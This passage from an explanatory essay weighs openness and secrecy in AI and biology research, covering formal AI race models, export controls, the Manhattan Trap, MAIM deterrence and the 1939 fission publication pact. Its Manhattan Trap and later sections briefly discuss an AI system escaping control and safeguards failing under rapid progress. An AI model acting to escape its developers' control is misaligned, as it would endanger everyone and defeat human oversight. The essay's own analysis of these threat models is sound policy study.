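Supporters of openness can reply that defences improve as well. If companies that make DNA to order screen their customers, or hospitals detect outbreaks sooner, an open model adds less danger than before. In the example, defences that prevented four-fifths of attacks would bring the chance back to 1%. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* accepts that better defences could keep marginal risk low as models improve. But its 2026 successor found little concrete evidence that most such measures work against harm from AI. It put recent funding commitments from industry-linked initiatives in the tens of millions of dollars, while private investment in generative AI reached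 $33.9 billion in 2024. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made society's resilience a separate research priority partly because preventing the misuse of open models is so hard.

They can also reply that one developer's restraint achieves little. Withholding the twentieth model would lower the chance of an attack from 5% to 4.8%, and the public would lose any benefits of that model. This is a fair objection to blaming a single company, but it is also a reason for a rule that binds all developers. *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, argues that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering everybody and that developers should coordinate instead.

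A third reply is to keep assessing marginal risk but also limit total risk. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* recommends that companies or regulators decide how much risk is tolerable and then measure each release against that fixed level. Tse and colleagues accept that small risks can accumulate, and they want developers to review the release threshold periodically and set it according to how well society can cope with misuse at the time. This meets the objection in principle and still allows open release of models that stay below the limit. However, Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

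## The case that racing leaves everyone worse off

Rules about publication do not remove the pressure to build quickly, which people who want competitors to stop racing consider the greater danger. They claim that a race harms the competitors as well as bystanders, because each competitor would prefer a slower and safer contest but cannot get one by slowing down alone. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of this claim, which later researchers have extended or revised.

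### A leader and a challenger

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

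A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the challenger can overtake only by choosing safety below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the challenger, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The challenger does better by overtaking if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, the highest level at which the challenger gains nothing by overtaking. If Δ is at least e, the leader can choose full safety.

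With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6 instead, the challenger could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4. The challenger's expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it stayed behind. With the same lead but enmity of only 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

The 60% risk hurts both teams, leaving the leader with 0.4 and the challenger with 0.2. If the challenger could bind itself not to overtake, the leader would choose full safety, and they would get 1 and 0.5. But the leader has no reason to trust a non-binding promise, because once it had chosen full safety, the challenger could get almost 0.8 by overtaking. People who accept the model therefore want binding agreements instead of relying on each developer's good intentions.

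The formula also supports Bostrom's concern that published methods could make a race closer. If publication halved the lead to 0.1, the chance of disaster would rise to 80%. However, Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing discoveries among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity. In this example, enmity would also have to halve to bring the risk back to 60%.

### Enmity, numbers and information

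The table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with capabilities varying randomly between 0 and 1. A team that drops all its precautions therefore gains as much as it would by going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
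| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes a race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is a race in which capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In such a race, only weak teams cut corners, and they are less likely to win when they have many rivals. In most cases, though, Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to merge.

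Developers could also reduce enmity by agreeing to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge to give part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Suppose the two teams with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 each pledge half the prize, and value donated money at 80% of money they keep. Their effective enmity falls to about 0.28, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 28%. The race is now worth 0.65 to the leader and 0.47 to the challenger, so both gain even after the donation. But every competitor has to join and trust the winner to pay, even though the winner may have become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

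Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is never higher, and usually lower, when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that discovers it is in a close contest has a reason to drop precautions. This suggests that developers could make a race more dangerous by publishing how capable their models are, even if they reveal nothing about how they built them. Armstrong and colleagues admit, however, that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. In 2013 they could also argue that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities because nobody knew how hard AI was, but complete ignorance is no longer possible because developers now compare their models on the same tests.

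That leaves a choice between private and public knowledge, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) is more favourable to openness. In the Armstrong model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary how much a lead raises the probability of victory, and find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead raises it a lot. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, public information is less risky than private information unless small leads are very decisive. In the journal version, Trager and his co-authors (2024) add that a state which overestimates its rival may also put too much into speed.

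### When rules help and when laggards hold back

A race does not always need regulation. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) imagine teams that must complete a number of development steps. Reckless teams work v times as fast as careful ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose all their gains. Teams tend to copy whatever behaviour is doing well.

In a short race for a large prize, two careful teams finish together and share it. Two reckless teams also share it, and they finish v times sooner, but they lose their winnings with probability p. Both teams would therefore do better if both were careful when p > 1 − 1/v. But careful behaviour spreads only if p > 1 − 1/(3v), which is a higher threshold, because a reckless team can take the whole prize from a careful rival.

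If recklessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are a 33% and a 78% chance of a setback. Above 78%, teams are careful without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they would all gain from being careful but end up being reckless, so regulation helps. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that regulation reduces welfare by slowing useful work. Welfare here means the developers' average payoff. A setback can at most wipe out their gains, so the result does not justify accepting a 30% chance of a disaster that would kill other people.

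In longer races, careful teams usually do better because teams earn more from each step than from the distant prize. In some conditions, they are so cautious that encouraging risk would raise welfare. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) finds that reckless behaviour becomes much less common when a few teams have many more connections to competitors than the rest. The paper suggests that regulators could influence the whole field through this well-connected minority.

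The danger of a race between states depends heavily on the state that is behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the dangerous laggard is both capable and highly hostile to the leader, because a less capable or less hostile one will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest that a leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to give up one dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries with it.

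In the Armstrong model, a disaster is never worse than losing everything a team could have won, which makes racing look more attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets a disaster be many times worse. In its model, each of two states either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and a small lead matters a great deal. The numbers are the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe victory.

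| | Both race | What happens in between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: both race or both pause, depending on trust | Above 8.9 |
| One state ahead by 0.2 | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the laggard races | Above 3.6 |

A pause can therefore be in a state's own interest, even if that state doesn't care about the rest of the world. But even if the leading state is willing to pause, a state that is behind may see a chance to overtake it.

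The same formulas show how progress in safety could increase the danger. Suppose two equal states consider a catastrophe three times as bad as victory is good, and trust each other enough to pause. Researchers then cut the risk of racing from 15% to 5% without slowing it down. A pause now holds only if the states consider a catastrophe at least 6.8 times as bad as victory is good, so both race and face a 5% risk instead of pausing safely. If they had already been racing, the same advance would have cut their risk by two-thirds.

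This preprint, which has not undergone peer review, understates the downsides of a pause. It counts the state's reduced chance of winning the race, but not the medicines and economic growth lost through the delay. Roussel and colleagues also argue that the conditions for a pause are closer to being met, and cite opinion polls, scientists' statements and international summits as evidence that people now consider the risk more serious. That evidence is a weak guide to how a president would weigh catastrophe against defeat.

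### How well the assumptions fit

All these models assume that safety work slows development. That is true when a developer delays a release for more testing. Other safety work can improve a product, since customers want a model that reliably follows instructions. Han and colleagues allow for this in part by supposing that a reckless team earns nothing from a step if others discover what it has done. The assumption that safety slows development fits best for precautions against rare catastrophes, which take time and may never attract customers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at most mental tasks, is faster and easier to develop without regard for its safety.

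Rendall and colleagues also point out that safety methods can spread from one competitor to another. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The leading state could make its rival safer this way without slowing down, though the rival might then race more willingly.

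The Armstrong model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every competitor. Bova and colleagues note that this could be true even if society survives the disaster, because governments might respond by banning the technology. Developers will take more risks than the model predicts if the harm falls mostly on the public, but they have more reason to be careful if it falls mostly on the careless developer, as in the basic version of Han's model. Han and colleagues report, however, that their results also hold when competitors share the setback.

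The model also does not explain why biologists would neglect safety to win a race. Their research has two features of the model, since an escaped pathogen could harm everyone and the priority rule gives a scientific race a clear winner. But losing credit for a discovery is nowhere near as bad as starting a pandemic, so e should be almost zero and every laboratory should take full precautions. Scientists who hurry anyway may believe that an accident is very unlikely, or leave others to suffer the harm. The model excludes both explanations by assuming that teams know exactly what risk they are taking and suffer the full consequences. Rendall and colleagues expect even responsible AI developers to disagree about what is safe, which could expose them to the unilateralist's curse.

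The assumption of a single winner is harder to defend for companies, which sell one generation of models after another and can survive in second place. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a beaten competitor might still build its own system. That would reduce the benefit of being first, but it would also mean that the danger remained even if a careful competitor won.

### The Manhattan Trap

The idea that a race between states has a single winner usually rests on the claim that the first country with superintelligence could dominate all the others militarily. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if this claim is true, racing is too dangerous. The paper takes the claim from people who want the United States to run an AI version of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and does not try to refute it.

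A decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, large enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman expect that if progress were gradual, the gains would spread between countries before any of them could pull far enough ahead. A state that wants only a general technological advantage therefore does not need to race to superintelligence.

If a sudden leap is possible, a nuclear-armed rival will see the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the leader could avoid an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the leader would have no rival to race against. The leader might keep its progress secret, but such a large project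 would be hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, but the race would then be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Espionage would let the rival keep up cheaply, but preventing it would give the rival more reason to attack.

The leader would also have to control the system it built, because a system that could defeat every army would be extremely dangerous if it escaped. The very rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to develop new safeguards, and those that worked on earlier systems might fail. Even if the leader kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup far more likely. An American victory could therefore end democracy in the United States, which the race was meant to protect.

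Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a Stag Hunt. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9, so a state would need to be only about 11% sure that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman use this reasoning to argue that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

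The 11% figure depends heavily on the payoff of zero for holding back while the rival races. If superintelligence gives total military dominance, that payoff might be −20, and a state would then have to be 72% sure that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a mutual race is also much worse than their payoff of 1 suggests. If it is worth −15, the required confidence falls to 38%. So people who agree that a race would be terrible can still disagree about how much trust is enough, because they disagree about how much worse it would be to lose.

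Another of their examples shows how a state could knowingly gamble with human survival. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, with equally bad results for Americans. A government concerned only with national survival would go ahead. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building it was below 10%.

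Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also name three dangers, but replace the threat to democracy with the possibility that the United States loses. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither China nor the United States would lightly go to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think a race could cause war in less deliberate ways. Governments might hand nuclear decisions to machines to save time. Governments also cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

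### How talk of a race could start one

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised the concern that describing AI development as a race encourages people to treat it as one. For this reason, Bova and colleagues mostly write "competition" instead of "race". In a Stag Hunt, a speech that makes one side doubt the other's restraint can start a race even if nobody's goals or technology have changed, and the other side's response will then make the speech seem correct.

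American officials have said and done much that China could respond to. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme to acquire AGI. President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues note that his administration cites the danger of losing ground to competitors when it argues against regulation, and continued to do so after the calls for a slowdown in September 2026.

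They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by what it says and does in public. They also see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public about the state of AI and stand to gain if the government fears falling behind. Some of those who tell the story probably believe it.

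China's public behaviour cannot rule out a secret programme, and Chinese leaders could decide to race for their own reasons, such as seeing American companies advance. The warning about race talk is also weaker if the contest is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because more careful language from Washington would then have little effect on China's decisions.

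## The case for staying ahead of rivals

People who want their country to stay ahead often agree that a race is dangerous, but they doubt that anyone can stop it. They argue that if somebody is going to build the technology anyway, it should be whoever will be most careful with it and abuse it least. Most people who make this argument in English mean the United States and its allies.

### Time to make it safe

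The best-known version of this argument for AI is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that AI would soon automate AI research and make years of progress in months. He argued that a small lead could then become an overwhelming military advantage, putting "the free world's very survival" at stake.

Aschenbrenner thought safety also depended on the lead. Keeping control of such rapidly improving systems would take careful work just when the United States had the most to lose by pausing development. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of it to do that work, but with a two-month lead it would have no margin. He also dismissed the idea of relying on a treaty, arguing that nuclear arms control can survive some cheating because a few extra warheads change little, whereas a few months' head start on superintelligence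 might be decisive. He wanted the United States to get clearly ahead and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they accepted its rules.

Supporters expect a lead to bring other benefits. Countries that build on American chips and models will tend to adopt American technical standards, which could include safety tests. The leader also gets the strongest tools first, so it can repair software or design vaccines before attackers have equally good tools. As with publication, this head start helps most when defences can reach people quickly.

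American officials more often treat the lead as the goal. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". At the New Delhi summit a year later, according to MeriTalk, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios recalled that Vance had tried to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan does not present America's lead as time to work on safety, though it does contain safety measures, including government tests of advanced models for national-security risks and a requirement that federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers.

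### The biotechnology commission

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a congressional advisory body, made a similar case for biology in April 2025. It described China as "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance" after prioritizing the field for 20 years, and said the United States had about three years to respond. The commission feared that Americans would come to depend on China for medicines and that the Chinese armed forces would benefit first from military uses of biotechnology. It asked Congress to spend at least $15 billion over five years, create a national coordinating office, and keep certain Chinese suppliers out of national-security work.

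Members of Congress introduced a bill for the coordinating office within days. In December 2025 Congress put several of the commission's other proposals into the annual defence act. The act also included a version of the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal purchases from and funding for "biotechnology companies of concern". Earlier drafts had named Chinese companies, but the final law leaves the government to draw up most of the list. The administration has also sought help from allies. *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), published by the White House, describes an agreement with Japan to coordinate AI exports, strengthen technology protection and make supply chains for biotechnology and medicines more resilient.

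The commission's argument is mainly about dependence, and it does not depend on there being a point at which one country wins. A country two years behind in vaccine technology still has vaccines, and nobody expects a small lead in biotechnology to grow suddenly into military dominance. The argument that a lead gives a country time for safety work therefore applies poorly to biology, although it was made for AI. The argument about defence applies better, since a country with strong vaccine makers can respond faster to an outbreak whatever its cause. But a lead would not prevent a laboratory accident in another country, and a pathogen that escaped there could still reach the leading country.

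### Guarding the lead

Those who want to stay ahead disagree about openness. Some would protect the lead by making their research harder to copy, and companies have commercial reasons to agree with them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules and could hold back strategic papers on generative AI for six months. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The new rules may slow the spread of dangerous methods, but the newspaper also reported that DeepMind was reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini model look bad, and outsiders need such results to judge a model.

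Competitors can also learn from a model they cannot download. In distillation, a developer collects another model's answers in bulk and trains its own model to imitate them. Leading American companies forbid competitors to do this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to gather more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A company can search for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but each request may look like an ordinary customer's.

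Advanced chips are easier to control because only a few companies can make them and they must be shipped. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, though not consistently. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. According to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026), no H200s had reached the ten approved Chinese buyers by mid-May. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's senior economic official, defended chip exports in Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*, saying that winning required "the best innovation and the most diffusion". He accepted that spreading American technology would create more competition.

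In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives China-based companies more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts renting them to such companies. Suppliers have to find out who owns the data centre's customers, including those who go through an intermediary.

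The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to the Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). If the forecast is right, perfect enforcement of the chip controls could remove up to two-fifths of the forecast total. The real effect will probably be smaller, because officials will consider licences case by case, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains, and Chinese companies can buy more chips at home. Shares in China's largest chipmaker rose by as much as 9% the day after the announcement.

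The same rule ended a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Trump administration had already declined to enforce the wider regulation that contained this control. American export policy now relies much more on restricting chips than models.

### An accord among allies

A lead in chips also depends on allies, who make much of the equipment and host many of the data centres. On 15 November 2026, the day before the Commerce Department released its rule, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The State Department's announcement lists the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, though an early report, EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*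 (2026), counted nine. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on technology supply chains that began in December 2025.

Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the declaration's official text. The signatories agree to safeguard "sensitive technologies", including knowledge and software as well as goods, that could give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. They also agree to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks that AI depends on. The text does not name China, list particular technologies or provide penalties. It commits the signatories to setting up working groups, and one of the five proposed would cover the security and resilience of AI. For now, each government still decides what to restrict.

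The governments may find it hard to go further, because protecting an American lead burdens some of them more than others. The next day's chip rule imposed new licence requirements on sales to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and excluded Israeli chip designers from a category exempt from some of the restrictions. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026 while lobbying against a proposed American law, the Match Act. The law would let Washington limit what the Dutch company ASML sells and services in China, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026).

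### Winning users by giving models away

Other people who want to stay ahead would release models openly. A developer that gives away its weights loses some sales, but it gains users who adapt the model, build products on it and grow used to its tools. Free weights also make it harder for the leader to charge the high prices that help pay for the next generation of models. This strategy suits a competitor that is slightly behind, since it has less to lose than the leader from being copied.

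Chinese developers have had some success with open release. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 when it released the weights of its R1 model, and other Chinese companies have since released many more open models. By September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), Chinese models were often cheaper than advanced American ones and by some measures just as capable. President Xi Jinping has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI, especially to poorer countries.

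The American AI Action Plan also supports open models. The plan says that such models could become global standards in business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value", and that the leading ones should be "founded on American values". It also calls for tighter chip controls. The two policies are compatible if China's main shortage is computing power, because an open model does not provide the chips to train its successor. They conflict if the model contains methods that Chinese developers lack, or if it saves them much of the cost of training.

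Companies that release open models for competitive reasons may not keep doing so. Alibaba has released many open models but kept its larger Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. A company that catches up with its rivals has more to protect, so people who value open weights for independent scrutiny cannot assume it will keep publishing them.

### China's position

China's government supports cooperation on AI safety, but it rejects the idea that one group of countries should lead and the rest follow. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct others. It also objects to technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt supply chains. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning also objected to exclusive groups when asked about the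 San Francisco Declaration, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Chinese officials see export controls as an attempt to hold their country back. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. China has also used its own exports as leverage. It restricted rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, so it opposes unilateral controls less in practice than in its statements.

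They were just as hostile to a proposal to slow down. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow worldwide, but he also wanted the United States to keep its lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access. Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook.

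This was predictable, since Amodei wanted China to cooperate on a slowdown while the United States limited what China could build. China might still accept a slowdown on equal terms. The official language also does not show that Chinese leaders are indifferent to the contest. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* quotes an essay in which the state security minister, Chen Yixin, described AI as a new arena of strategic rivalry between major powers. Chen cited American restrictions as evidence that the United States is competing, and American supporters of a lead can cite his description as evidence that China is competing too.

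### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is based on the same danger that Katzke and Futerman describe, that a frightened rival could attack the leader's project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. Like Katzke and Futerman, they oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

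Hendrycks and colleagues propose instead that states rely on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence. They might begin by spying on the project, then use cyberattacks to corrupt its training runs or disrupt its power supply, and bomb its data centres if all else fails. A state that expects this response has little reason to make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already vulnerable to such attacks. To make the arrangement more stable, they suggest that states agree on which actions would trigger which responses and build large data centres away from cities. They would still have the United States compete in chips and military AI, and keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists.

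The main objection to MAIM, made by Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that a state has to recognise a dangerous project in time. During the Cold War each side could see a missile launch and retaliate afterwards. MAIM requires a state to act before its rival succeeds, on evidence that may be unclear. A data centre training a commercial model looks much like one training a model that would give its owner a decisive advantage, and an important advance in algorithms may not require any new building. A state that waits for certainty may act too late, but acting on suspicion could start a war over an ordinary product.

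Supporters can reply that deterrence works under uncertainty, since a state may avoid suspicious projects if it thinks an attack is even moderately likely. A project large enough to produce superintelligence would also employ many people and use enormous amounts of electricity, which would help spies find it. This reply is reasonable for the largest projects, but it also means that poor information could provoke the attacks that the strategy is meant to prevent. Sabotage might also only delay a developer that kept copies of its work.

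### Would the leader spend the lead?

Aschenbrenner's argument is incomplete, because a lead provides time for safety only if the leader slows down to use it. How a country gains its lead also matters. In the invented example below, American developers would build a dangerous system after 36 months and Chinese developers after 42.

| Policy | United States builds it after | China builds it after | American lead |
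|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 36 months | 42 months | 6 months |
| The United States speeds up, and China learns from its progress | 24 months | 36 months | 12 months |
| Export controls delay China | 36 months | 48 months | 12 months |

Speeding up doubles the lead, but it leaves everyone only 36 months to prepare instead of 42, even if the United States uses the whole lead for safety. Export controls produce the same lead and leave 48 months. Speeding up still helps if the essential safety work takes, say, nine months and cannot begin until the system is nearly finished. If researchers can do most of the work earlier, the date when China catches up matters more than the size of the lead. The comparison also depends on how much each policy affects China. Speeding up would not reduce preparation time if American progress did not help Chinese developers, and export controls could lose their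 benefit if they drove China to build better chips of its own.

Even a long national lead may not let any single company pause without falling behind. If several American companies are a year ahead of China but only weeks apart, a company that stops for six months is overtaken by another American company. To use the national lead for a pause, the government would have to make all the companies stop, or let them agree to stop.

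President Trump has shown little interest in making them stop. In September 2026, after a summit at which the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, he claimed that the United States was at least a year ahead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He added that people he did not name wanted to stop its progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Trump treats the lead as a reason to keep going, whereas Amodei wanted to use it to make a slower pace possible. Amodei's position is at least coherent, but it requires a government that shares that purpose as well as a country that is ahead.

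The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 there was strong evidence that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that December for this reason. Almost all his colleagues stayed. Their other reasons to continue included the war with Japan and scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

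## Does publication spread dangerous capability?

Physicists in the United States, some of whom later worked on the atomic bomb, tried to keep the knowledge behind it from Germany by not publishing it. Their attempt is good evidence of how withholding research can affect a rival state. It is less useful for judging whether an unskilled person could use a published method, which matters more in biology, or how quickly competitors catch up with a company that keeps its methods secret, which matters more in AI.

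### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom, and published almost at once. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, saw the danger sooner than most because he had realised in 1933 that if an atom struck by one neutron released two, the reaction could spread from atom to atom and perhaps power a bomb.

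According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history based on the physicists' papers and interviews, Szilard wrote on 2 February 1939 to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group of nuclear physicists in Paris. Szilard warned that physicists might have to stop publishing on chain reactions, and said he would cable if they agreed on a plan. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French group assumed he had given up. In March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had just found the same thing at Columbia University. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted a majority vote and asked the journal Physical Review to delay publishing their papers.

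Szilard's friends then cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, so that nobody could dispute who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed. Joliot-Curie's group refused in early April, partly because they believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. If somebody broke it, the French could lose the credit and then the money they needed to develop nuclear power. A news agency had wrongly reported that an American group had already announced their result, which made it look as if the pact had already been broken.

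On 22 April French physicists published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, enough for a chain reaction. The true figure is about 2.5. Physicists in Germany promptly wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and a British physicist warned his government. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

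Those programmes would probably have begun anyway, though somewhat later. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that only two people are known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before fission became public. Within about a week of the news, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of it independently. Fission was the hard discovery, and once the Berlin chemists had published it, others could easily think of the chain reaction.

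American physicists mostly kept publishing for about another year, according to Smyth's official account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. Szilard withheld one of his papers and suggested a fund to compensate young physicists, who would lose the chance to make a name. Opinion changed in mid-1940, as Germany overran France. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and a committee of physicists decided which to hold back. The government had no part in this arrangement. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the physicists' public spirit. After the war the army agreed to release much of the withheld research, and APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement to Physical Review asking for its publication.

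The table combines Weart's account with Ord's to show what happened to four findings.

| Finding | What the physicists did with it | What other countries did |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neutrons released by fission, April 1939 | The French published it | Physicists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments |
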